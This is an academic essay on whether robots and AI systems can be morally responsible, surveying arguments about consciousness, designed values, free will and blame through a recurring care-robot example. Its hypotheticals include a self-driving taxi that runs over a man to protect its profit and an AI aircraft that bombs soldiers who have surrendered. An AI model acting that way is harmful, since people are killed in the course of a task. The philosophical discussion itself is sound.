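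A mental state has *access consciousness* if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work, whether or not the state feels like anything. A robot that knew the lift was broken and used that to plan another route would have something like it. Semler assumes that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the dispute is about the phenomenal kind. Below, "conscious" means phenomenally conscious.

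### An argument with a blank in it

The argument against responsible robots has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it has capacity *C*.
2. Only a phenomenally conscious being can have *C*.
3. Robots are not phenomenally conscious.
4. Therefore, robots are not morally responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but which premise needs defending depends on what capacity *C* stands for. If *C* is the ability to feel remorse, premise 2 is true by definition, but defenders of the argument must explain why a responsible agent must be able to feel remorse. If *C* is the ability to act on an intention, hardly anyone will dispute premise 1, but premise 2 looks doubtful. The argument needs a capacity that makes both premises plausible.

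| Capacity put in for *C* | Does responsibility require it? | Does it require consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on intentions | Yes, on most accounts | Doubtful |
| Having moral concepts | Yes, on most accounts | Doubtful for "equality", less so for "pain" |
| Responding to moral reasons | Yes, on most accounts | Only if a reason must be felt |
| Understanding harm | Yes, on many accounts | Only if nobody can understand pain without having felt any |
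| Feeling guilt or shame | Disputed | Yes, by definition |

The argument concerns what kind of being can be responsible, not what must be in its mind on each occasion. A nurse who forgets to give a patient his tablets at eight o'clock has no thought of them then, conscious or unconscious, but she may still be to blame.

Companies seem to be a counterexample, since people hold them responsible without supposing that a company feels anything. Semler allows that defenders of the argument could trace a company's responsibility back to its conscious members, but a robot has no such members.

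### Himma on accountable agents

Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), takes a moral agent to be something accountable for its behaviour. A tree's growth is not an action, and dogs act without being accountable for what they do. Himma thinks accountability requires both the ability to choose one's acts freely and knowledge of right and wrong.

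He divides this knowledge into four abilities. The agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "obligatory", understand basic moral principles, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases. The care robot would need the concept of duty and the principle that carers shouldn't leave patients without their medicine. It would have to see that the broken lift makes this principle relevant, and conclude that it should call somebody.

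Himma admits that these conditions do not mention consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. One reason he gives is that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. This is a poor reason for thinking that the four abilities themselves require consciousness, because an agent could apply a principle correctly without ever feeling ashamed. What it supports is a version of the argument in which *C* is the capacity for pride and shame. A robot could then have all four abilities and still not be accountable, and Himma would need to show that accountability depends on these feelings. (The claim that what cannot suffer cannot be punished has the same structure.)

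### A zombie in the nursing home

Carissa Véliz (2021) proposes a more promising capacity in *Moral zombies*. She argues that a responsible agent must understand harm, and that only a being that can feel is able to understand it. Her argument uses a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind.

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Philosophers invented zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If a creature could be physically just like us but not conscious, consciousness would have to be something more than our bodies. Véliz uses the idea to ask about moral agency instead. Her *moral zombie* behaves exactly as a moral agent would, but feels no pain, empathy or guilt. It can do harm, but that doesn't make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can do harm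 too. Véliz concludes that it doesn't make sense to call the zombie a moral agent.

A zombie duplicate of the nurse is identical to her except that it has no conscious experience. At seven the zombie says it will bring the tablets at eight, but it forgets and arrives at half past nine. It blushes, apologises, explains what happened, and sets an alarm every evening from then on. The patient could never detect the difference. If the real nurse is responsible for the late dose and the zombie is not, only the zombie's lack of experience can explain why.

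The care robot is a much weaker test because it differs from the nurse in more than any lack of consciousness. It has no life outside its rounds, few of the nurse's skills, and only the purposes people gave it. Someone who feels sure that the robot isn't responsible may be reacting to any of these differences. Véliz recognises this, and calls existing algorithms only "something like functional moral zombies", because they resemble us in some tasks, such as selecting job candidates, but lack other capacities, such as developing a passion for French comedies.

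Véliz argues that accountable agents guide their conduct by recognising other people's moral claims, which requires some idea of what it is like to be harmed. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason if it has never felt pain. Similarly, she says that when a robot offers to carry somebody's shopping, the weight of the bags is not a reason for the robot, only an instruction. Its so-called values would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Like Hume, she thinks that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, so a being that cannot feel cannot value anything or act for moral reasons.

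In her view, a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough, and an agent need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, makes a similar argument about care work. He argues that an unconscious caring robot might follow the rules of good care but would not know why following them was good. Human beings know from experience how much suffering indifference and rudeness can cause.

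Some of Véliz's other points have little to do with feeling. She says that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after considering what it does, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Like Purves and his colleagues, she doubts that rules can capture morality, since a rule against making people cry goes wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Sparrow (2021) goes further in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objecting that the whole project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken view of ethics. These objections may count against many real machines, but the nurse's zombie duplicate would recognize that the child should be vaccinated, and anyone who could persuade the nurse to become a pacifist could also persuade the duplicate. The case for a consciousness requirement therefore rests on the claim that understanding and valuing depend on feeling.

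### Semler on action and moral concepts

Semler asks readers to imagine helping to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except consciousness. Semler argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

People drive without being aware of every touch on the brake, so not all action is conscious. On the standard account, beliefs, desires and intentions lie behind an action, and Semler argues that these mental states do not have to be felt either. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a pen for the whiteboard and feel no longing for it. If the care robot had states that played the same roles, it could intend to bring the tablets.

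But Semler's absent-minded driver is at least awake. In May 1987 a Canadian named Ken Parks drove to his mother-in-law's house and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking, and a jury acquitted him. Hatcher's *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* opens with this case and argues that people can be blameworthy only for responses to reasons of which they are conscious, because blame presupposes a kind of control that is distinctive of persons. Parks steered and braked, so he had some control, but presumably not that kind. Hatcher's argument weakens Semler's example, because people may not have to answer for skilful behaviour that they carry out without consciousness.

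It is less clear that Parks was not responsible because he lacked experience. A sleepwalker also can't use most of what he knows to guide what he is doing, which is a failure of access consciousness. A robot that could use all its information in deciding what to do would not have that defect, even if it felt nothing. The case therefore supports requiring access consciousness, which Semler already accepts.

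Semler thinks toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. The concept of equality doesn't seem to involve any particular feeling. The concept of a promise may include what it is like to be bound by one or to have one broken, but Semler thinks a person could have the concept without either experience.

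Pain is the hardest case. Only someone who has felt pain knows what it is like, but people also think about pain from the outside, as when someone else is suffering. A robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behavior. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

Raffaele Rodogno, whom Semler discusses, compares "wrong" with "red". A blind woman with a device that measures light could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. She would miss some connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how colours look. Rodogno thinks that an agent without moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind woman surely has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and even why it does.

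This reply is good but limited, because the blind woman learns about colours and moods from people who can see. A robot could borrow the concept of wrongness from people in the same way. That would nearly always be enough in a nursing home, but it might not be where people have not yet decided what is wrong. Bernáth points out that people can revise inherited moral rules in light of what they have felt. A robot with a borrowed concept would have to wait for them to do so.

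### Feeling the pull of a reason

Responding to moral reasons, in Semler's sense, begins with noticing morally relevant facts. People often notice somebody's pain because they wince in sympathy themselves, but somebody can also tell them about it. For Semler it matters only that the agent gets the information. A care robot might get it from what a patient says or from her face. Feelings can also make people judge badly, especially when their own interests are involved, so a robot without feelings might sometimes judge better.

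Véliz objects that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason before the reason can move it. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, borrows an example from Warren Quinn that makes this objection more precise. A man is disposed to turn on any radio that is off, though he doesn't enjoy doing it or think that any good will come of it. In one sense he wants radios to be on, but wanting this doesn't make his behaviour any more sensible. The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks this is because the man has no disposition to feel a desire to turn them on. If Smithies is right, the behaviour of a robot that was merely disposed to deliver tablets would be no more sensible than the man's.

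The example is a problem for Semler, who describes desires by what they do rather than how they feel. But Quinn himself thought that the radio man lacked the belief that turning on radios leads to something good. Mogensen holds that either a feeling or a belief of this kind can make an action intelligible. A robot that judged it good for the patient to have her tablets would then have a reason to bring them, whatever it felt. It may be hard to say when a machine makes such a judgement rather than just storing a sentence, but that difficulty isn't obviously about feeling.

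Mogensen also discusses Vulcans, imaginary beings from David Chalmers's work. Vulcans are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen asks whether they can be wronged, but they can also be used to test Véliz's view. Suppose a Vulcan nurse said she would come at eight and knew the harm a missed dose could do, but stayed in the office to finish a crossword. She seems to be to blame, though Véliz would have to deny it. If she is, a responsible agent need not be sentient, but it might still have to be conscious in some other way.

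### Can a being that has never felt pain understand harm?

Semler's account of moral understanding mentions only reasoning abilities, and many people will think it leaves out empathy. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive* empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from *affective* empathy, which is feeling it too, and only affective empathy requires consciousness.

Psychopaths are often good at the first and poor at the second. Véliz cites them as intelligent people who can report what others think is wrong but have no moral conviction of their own. Semler replies that they may understand morality perfectly well but be bad moral agents, or that their trouble may be with governing themselves rationally. In any case, psychopaths are weak evidence for Véliz because they are sentient. She acknowledges that they might seem to be a counterexample, and answers that sentience is necessary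 for moral agency but not sufficient.

Her better objection is that an agent needs at least a little experience of pleasure and pain to understand any harm. Semler answers with cases where people's understanding does not seem to come from their own experience. A woman, Mel, has been sad, but this does not qualify her to say she understands depression. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

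These examples do not fully answer the objection, because everyone in them has felt something bad, and Véliz requires no more than that. People may well understand why an octopus's pain matters because they know what their own pain is like, even if the octopus's is very different. Semler concedes this and says the argument is somewhat speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

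Still, Semler is right to ask why a small amount of experience should matter so much. Suppose a robot knows that pain is bad, what causes it, and how much people will give up to avoid it. On Véliz's view, the robot does not understand harm, but it might begin to if it felt the pain of a stubbed toe just once. Véliz says that people imagine the consequences of an action, flinch at the memory of pain, and so hold back. This plausibly describes how people avoid hurting one another, but it doesn't show that nothing else could keep an agent from causing harm.

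Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers its victim compensation. Semler sees no good reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. This seems right if responsibility means answerability. The zombie nurse can explain and justify what she did as well as the conscious one can. A patient who learned that the nurse was a zombie would probably still think the nurse had owed her the tablets, though she might well think the apology was empty. Semler accepts that the argument doesn't refute theories of responsibility that give emotions a central place, such as those of P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker.

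Semler claims to have at least shifted the burden of proof to those who say consciousness is necessary. This claim is fair for action and moral concepts. The burden is more evenly shared for moral understanding, because every agent known to understand harm could also feel it.

### Does consciousness do anything?

Some philosophers reject the consciousness requirement more bluntly. Jaap Hage argues that physical events have only physical causes, so conscious experiences as such make no difference to what people do. He concludes that they can't explain why a human would be responsible and a machine would not. He thinks people attribute responsibility to one another because doing so has good results, and that they could attribute it to machines for the same reason. Bernáth calls this the Extension Argument and finds a version of it in Daniel Dennett's work.

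Bernáth objects that the argument uses science to discredit the moral conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility, but then depends on a more contested conviction, that an agent is responsible if it is useful to treat it as responsible. He adds that the scientific claim is also disputed. His objection is convincing, because someone who asks whether the nurse was responsible wants to know what happened at eight o'clock, not what blaming her would achieve. Semler's reply avoids this weakness, because Semler agrees that feelings often guide human moral decisions and denies only that they are indispensable.

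*Artificial Persons* (2026) makes a similarly strong claim about personhood, that artificial persons need not be conscious or sentient. Philosophers who think that phenomenal consciousness has little moral importance in general, such as Carruthers, Kammerer and Levy, may easily accept this. To persuade anyone else, the claim needs the kind of argument Semler gives, which considers each capacity in turn.

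### Whether present machines are conscious

Semler and Véliz could agree about which machines are conscious and still disagree about whether consciousness matters for responsibility, so premise 3 is a separate question. Veit reports in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) hold that current large language models seem to lack phenomenal consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that only living systems are conscious, which counts against consciousness in today's dominant kinds of AI. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he leaves room for other kinds that are "in some relevant sense alive".

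According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), people can attribute to an AI system a morality of its own, in a social sense, whether or not it is conscious. How people treat machines is therefore not good evidence about whether a responsible agent must be conscious. The paper leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires consciousness.

Barrow (2022), in a summary of *Moral Zombies*, points out that nobody can establish from the outside whether something is sentient. This is awkward for Véliz, who wants to identify moral agents so that people know whom to hold to account. She replies that nobody can prove that rocks are not sentient either, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think algorithms are. Barrow answers that algorithms, unlike rocks, affect people's lives independently of human beings, so a mistake about them would matter more.

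Even a reliable test for consciousness would not show whether a robot was responsible. Mogensen imagines a sea creature whose only experience is hearing a low, muffled tone. A care robot whose only experience was such a tone would be conscious, but that would not make it any better able to answer for missing a patient's dose.

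## Whether a designed agent can be free enough to be responsible

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), the Helsinki philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot would not be responsible for what it did even if engineers gave it consciousness, emotions, the ability to reflect on its values and every other capacity a moral agent needs. Their reason is that a product of engineering cannot be autonomous in the relevant sense. Roboticists therefore could not answer this objection by promising to build the missing capacity into the next model, as they can when philosophers say that robots lack feeling or moral understanding.

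On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, a care robot with all the nurse's abilities would not be to blame for the missed tablets. They would also deny it the modest share of responsibility that Loh's account could give it, because they hold that only a moral agent can be even partly responsible, whether alone or in a team with humans.

### An argument from the robot's past

Hakli and Mäkelä don't mean autonomy in the engineering sense. They mean self-government, which includes some control over one's own values. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, a paper from 2016, argue roughly as follows:

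1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some extent.
2. An agent is autonomous in what it does only if the values behind its actions are authentically its own.
3. A value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not itself bring this about.
4. Every robot has at least one goal that its engineers gave it and that it cannot get rid of.
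5. Whatever the robot later learns to value or do is rooted in that goal.
6. Therefore, robots are not autonomous in what they do, and so are not responsible for it.

None of these premises concerns determinism, the thesis that earlier causes settle everything that happens. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that an agent could be autonomous in a deterministic world, a position known as *compatibilism*. They object only to one way of acquiring values.

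### Ann, Beth and the devil's creature

The middle premises come from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who compares two colleagues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann does philosophy for twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to instill those values in Beth and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now works as Ann does and loves it. If she examines her new values critically, she approves of them, just as Ann would approve of her own.

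Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant way, he concludes that the difference lies in how they acquired their values.

His account uses the term *pro-attitude* for a value, desire or preference. A pro-attitude is *practically unsheddable* if the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could give it up or greatly weaken it. Such an attitude can still be authentic if the agent made it unsheddable herself. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (De Marco, 2021) discusses Pat, a mediocre father who felt guilty and spent years deliberately becoming a better one. Pat developed his parental values himself, though they are now so strong that he could not quickly change them.

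Beth's case doesn't transfer directly to the care robot, because the robot had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore use another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent with some unsheddable values. The agent had no control over its mental life yet, so the devil didn't bypass any, but Mele still thinks it reasonable to call these values compelled.

In a robot's case, the engineers take the place of the devil. Hakli and Mäkelä think this is so even though robots learn and can behave in ways that surprise their makers. A robot with no goal would do nothing and therefore learn nothing, so somebody has to give it a starting goal. This could be a *reward function*, which scores outcomes and which the robot learns to maximise. The care robot may learn for itself to leave early when the lift is busy, but it does this because delivering tablets late lowers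 its score.

### Philosophers who deny that the past matters

Harry Frankfurt rejects premise 3. He thinks a person is responsible for an action if she identifies with the desires that produced it, however she came to identify with them. He accepts that a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Gary Watson argues that if being determined by another agent took away our freedom, being determined by nature would too. On such *non-historical* views, a robot that wholeheartedly endorsed its goals could be responsible, whoever chose them.

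These views have an unattractive consequence. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* gives a nastier version of Beth's story, in which she is exceptionally sweet until a surgeon implants a murderer's values in her while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she correctly judges that it fits her new values, and she acts on it. Frankfurt would have to hold her responsible, which seems very harsh. The past does seem to matter when somebody has replaced the values an agent already had.

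It is less obvious that a designer's influence matters when the agent had no earlier values to replace. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a human zygote in a deterministic world, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. Ernie has excellent self-control and decides by rational deliberation. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, who is exactly like him but was conceived normally. Many people will think that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, even though nobody changed any of Ernie's values.

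John Martin Fischer disagrees about cases like Ernie's. He discusses Derk Pereboom's character Professor Plum, who kills someone named White. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* quotes a version in which neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly selfish just before he decides. In another version, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. Fischer excuses Plum when they press the button, because the reasoning isn't his own, but not when they programmed him from the start, because he never had any other way of reasoning. By that standard, a robot's original programming would not excuse what it does.

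Mele advises compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and responsible too. Ernie's case differs from that of the devil's creature, which Mele also invented. Ernie grows up, forms values and can presumably reconsider them as other adults do, whereas the creature has some values from the start that it can't change. If this inability, rather than being designed, is what counts against the creature, then Hakli and Mäkelä overstate their own argument when they write that robots cannot be responsible because other agents designed them.

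Hakli and Mäkelä could instead say that the robot is not responsible because somebody *else's* intentions lie behind its values. Some philosophers explain Ernie's case this way, and it would separate engineers from blind nature. But Hakli and Mäkelä explicitly say that a compelled value need not come from an agent. Engineers also know far less than Diana does. The care robot's programmers did not foresee the broken lift, and they certainly did not intend the robot to leave a patient without her tablets.

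### Genes, upbringing and reward functions

The nurse did not choose her genes or her parents, and she owes them much of her concern for patients. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this comparison and reply that the kind of determination matters, not determination itself. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that this does not answer Frankfurt and Fischer, who as compatibilists already accept that a determined agent can be responsible. They want to know what relevant difference there is between a designed agent's history and an ordinary person's, and Hakli and Mäkelä do not explain this.

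The concession that someone can be compelled without an agent doing the compelling makes this harder to answer. Evolution gave the nurse an aversion to pain and a wish for company, which she did not choose and probably could not get rid of. These early likes and dislikes partly shaped everything she has since learned to value. If that is enough to make a robot's later values inauthentic, it makes hers inauthentic too.

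Hakli and Mäkelä's story about a soldier's son suggests a better answer. The son adopts many of his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he begins to feel uncomfortable, reflects on his goals, goes through a crisis and ends up a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä find it hard to imagine a robot doing this.

| Agent | Did anyone replace earlier values? | Did anyone intend the result? | Can the agent revise its values? |
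|---|---|---|---|
| Beth the philosopher | Yes | Yes, the dean | As well as Ann can |
| The soldier's son | No | Largely, his father | Yes |
| Ernie | No | Yes, Diana | Presumably, like other adults |
| The devil's creature | No | Yes, the devil | Not the unsheddable ones |
| A robot with a fixed reward function | No | Yes, its engineers | Not the goal of a high score |

The robot differs from the soldier's son only in the last column, so room for revision is the best candidate for the difference between engineering and upbringing. That difference is one of degree. Someone who grows up in an isolated sect may have very little room to revise her beliefs, perhaps less than a robot has, and many people would blame her less for that reason.

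Gudmunsen discusses an example from Bartek Chomanski that shows how engineering could leave a designed agent almost no freedom. Suppose engineers build artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving human beings. Even if these servants can reflect on their desires, they would find it psychologically nearly impossible to choose another life. It is troubling that a nursing home would want robots much like these.

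Gudmunsen shares the intuition that such servants are not responsible, but thinks some kinds of design could produce autonomous agents. He thinks the most promising is to let artificial agents evolve. Evolution would help if robots fail to be responsible because somebody intended their values. It may not help if the problem is that robots can't give up their values, since an evolved robot might be just as unable to do so.

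### What a robot would need to revise its values

The soldier's son already recoiled from killing, and he drew on that aversion to revise the values his father had taught him. He did not judge them from a neutral position outside all his values. A robot would similarly need to treat its goal as open to question, care about something else that could count against the goal, and act differently once it had changed its mind.

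A single fixed reward function makes it difficult for a robot to be free enough to be responsible. The care robot could stop using the lift, or even stop delivering tablets, if that raised its score. But it would never have a reason to reject the score, because it has no other standard to judge it by. Darwall defines personal autonomy as forming one's own ultimate ends, and Loh doubted that robots could have even a functional equivalent.

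Mele's definition concerns whether an agent's *psychology* prevents it from creating conditions in which it could shed a value, so the robot would not need to be able to rewrite its own code. If the care robot came to think that its punctuality was making it neglect frightened patients, it could ask the technicians to change its goal, much as a person might ask a therapist for help. It would fail Mele's test if its design made it unable to want such a change.

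We can also doubt that a reward function is a pro-attitude. Hakli and Mäkelä say it counts as one if we take the *intentional stance*, Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. But engineers can use a reward function during training and leave it out of the finished machine. The robot on the ward would then have only the dispositions that training produced, and these need not include a desire for high scores. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many descendants, yet many people want no children. Premise 4 is therefore weaker than it looks. Still, engineers could keep training the robot until it had whatever attitudes they wanted, and the robot might find those equally hard to give up.

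### List's three conditions for free will

Christian List asks how much freedom an AI system can have without asking where its goals came from. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action to choose from.
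- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Causal control involves two conditional claims. If the care robot had not intended to ring the nurse, it would not have rung her, and if it had intended to ring her in other, similar circumstances, it would have. When both are true, the intention explains the call better than any exact state of the robot's circuits does.

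List argues that a robot running a deterministic program can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose the robot is standing by the broken lift at five to eight. A complete description of its circuits allows only one next step. A description of its beliefs and goals fits many different circuit states, some of which lead to a phone call and others to waiting, so both options are open at that level. A roulette ball's landing place is also open on any rough description, but the ball fails the other conditions because it has no goals or intentions.

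List would ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as an agent that makes choices clearly improves the explanation of its behaviour. This excludes thermostats and chess computers, whose behaviour can be explained adequately, and arguably more simply, in mechanical terms. It would also exclude a care robot that only followed a short table of instructions. If a system is so complex that mechanical explanations become unworkable, List thinks the case for its free will could be as good as the case for human free will. He does not settle whether any current system qualifies.

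Free will in this sense is not enough for responsibility. List treats free will as a descriptive notion that helps explain behaviour, while responsibility is normative and also requires a capacity for moral thinking. Great apes plausibly choose between alternatives and control what they do, but they largely lack that capacity. List still regards free will as necessary, because the richer abilities of a moral agent could not arise without it.

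Hakli and Mäkelä could accept nearly all of this. After the brainwashing, Beth still has goals, options and control over her actions, and she can think about morality as well as Ann can. List says free will does not require control over everything that shaped one's character, because that would make free will impossible for anyone. His conditions therefore support the claim that the robot can choose, but they give no reason to think the values guiding its choices are authentic. Mäkelä has also argued that it would be unfair to hold an organised group responsible, because its members control its values, whereas List thinks corporations can have free will of their own. Hakli and Mäkelä admit that the argument about groups does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control.

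How much a robot's past matters may depend on the kind of responsibility at issue. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would reduce its profit. They argue that the taxi is blameworthy in the attributability sense, since its conduct shows a lack of good will. If so, who gave the taxi its goal seems irrelevant, because the taxi is indifferent to the man's life either way. Answerability is more demanding, since a taxi that could only cite a goal it was unable to question could explain its action but hardly justify it.

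*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that because the behaviour of AI systems derives from programmed or trained objectives, responsibility stays with the people who design these systems and delegate tasks to them. Those people surely are responsible for a great deal, but the origin of a system's goals does not by itself show that they alone are responsible. A father who raises his son to kill is to blame for what the son does, and the grown son may be to blame as well.

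### A history that would answer the objection

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection would lose most of its force if a robot's starting goals did not determine which values it ended up with. Engineers could investigate this by placing copies of the same robot in different nursing homes. If every copy came to value the same things regardless of what happened to it, the engineers' original choice would best explain those values. If the copies came to differ because they had met different people and considered different reasons, they would be more like siblings who grew up apart. Differences produced by a random-number generator would not weaken the objection.

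The robot would also need to have formed its later values using its own judgement, without anyone having overwritten them since. Beth's story fits robots best on this point. If a care robot had developed its own view of good care over several years, an overnight update that replaced this view would do to it what the dean did to Beth. The robot would have a good excuse for what it did the next morning. The excuse would weaken if the robot later had time to examine the new values and was able to reject them. Updating its map of the building would not undermine its responsibility, and neither would giving it reasons to change its mind.

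The robot would also need a real opportunity to reject what its makers wanted. Most nursing homes would not want a robot that might stop caring whether patients got their tablets. They could keep the power to halt the robot, as Aijaz recommends, without making it less autonomous in Mele's sense, because halting it does not change its values. But they would have to give up the power to rewrite those values whenever they disliked its conclusions.

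## Whether robots can be blamed and held to account

The patient who missed her tablets may be angry with the care robot without first considering whether its values are authentically its own. The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that we could learn more about responsibility from this sort of anger than from theories of free will. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he called such responses *reactive attitudes*, which include resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt. People have these attitudes because they care whether others treat them with goodwill, contempt or indifference. If a stranger treads on someone's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the person has good reason to resent him only if he acted out of contempt.

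Strawson described two ways resentment can lose its point. Sometimes people learn something about the action, for example that a nurse was late because somebody had locked her in the medicine room. They stop resenting the lateness but still see her as someone they could resent. In other cases they learn something about the agent, such as that it is a small child or has a severe mental illness. They then tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage, treat or train the agent. They may still feel fear, pity or fondness, but not resentment.

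The technician who repairs the care robot takes the objective attitude toward it, while the patient who asks it "How could you?" resents it. If it is never fitting to resent a robot, the patient is making the same mistake as someone who resents a baby for crying at night.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about an agent, such as whether it could have acted otherwise, settle whether it is responsible, and that people should blame it only if it is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, call this kind of view *response-independent*. It treats people's reactive attitudes as at best a fairly good guide to who is responsible. They call Strawson's kind of view *response-dependent*, because it holds that responsibility consists in these attitudes. Roughly, an agent is responsible for something if and only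 if people typically hold it responsible.

That rough version can't be right because, as Oimann and Tollon point out, young children would not become responsible if most people started blaming them. Defenders of response-dependence usually add that the attitude must be *fitting*, meaning that there is a distinctive kind of reason to feel it. So the robot would not be responsible just because everyone in the nursing home resented it, or because resenting it made them feel better.

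But this addition brings back many of the old questions about capacities. If resentment is a response to somebody's lack of regard, it fits only agents capable of regard for people. A response-dependent theorist then has to ask whether the care robot has that capacity, much as Loh asks whether it has judgement. The two sides still disagree about why the capacity matters. On the response-dependent view, it matters because human resentment depends on it. If people stopped caring about regard and came to resent anything that let them down, the class of responsible agents might grow on this view. A response-independent theorist would say that people had just become worse at telling who was responsible.

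### Sparrow on punishing machines

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. It has reasons for doing so (perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources), but they don't justify the attack. A human pilot who did the same could be put on trial.

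Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not fully predict or control a system that they had designed to make its own choices. It would also be unfair to blame the officer, because the orders did not fully determine what the machine did. His argument against blaming the machine is roughly this:

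1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it is possible to punish it.
2. It is possible to punish an agent only if it can suffer.
3. Machines cannot suffer.
4. Therefore, machines cannot be morally responsible.

Since somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*.

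Premise 1 ties responsibility too closely to punishment. A nurse who stole from a patient and died the same night was responsible for the theft, though nobody could punish her. Sparrow could reply that she was at least the *kind* of being people can punish. The Vulcan nurse with her crossword, who never feels pain or distress, is a harder case for him. If she is to blame, then either nobody can punish her and premise 1 is false, or people can punish her without making her suffer and premise 2 is false.

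There are independent reasons to doubt premise 2. Punishment often consists in taking away something that the agent is trying to keep, such as money, freedom or a licence to practise. Courts fine companies, which don't feel anything. Punishment can also deter and reform, and neither purpose obviously requires suffering. Taking the care robot off the medicine round wouldn't by itself be a punishment, since the nursing home would do the same with a faulty trolley. It would look more like one if the robot had wanted to keep the round and understood that it had lost it because of what it did to the patient. If the robot met those conditions, it isn't clear why it would also have to be unhappy.

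Premise 3 seems true of present robots, but future ones might be different. Sparrow answers that a machine that could suffer would deserve as much protection as the soldiers it was supposed to replace, so sending it to war would bring no moral gain. This is a good reason not to build such a weapon, but no reason to doubt that the machine would be responsible if somebody built it anyway.

His argument is stronger if it is only about accountability, in the sense that includes resentment and penalties. Even then, it depends on the further claim that these responses are pointless or unfair unless they hurt the agent. It has little bearing on answerability, since an agent that nobody could hurt might still be able to explain and justify what it did.

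### Gogoshin on reliable good behaviour

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, follows Strawson in starting from people's actual practices, but she thinks these practices demand much less of an agent than most philosophers suppose. In practice, people mostly respond to behaviour. They cannot observe one another's motives, and they rarely ask someone who has done the right thing why she did it. When they ask a wrongdoer, he often makes up a reason afterwards. A man who helps somebody to impress bystanders usually gets the same thanks as one who cares.

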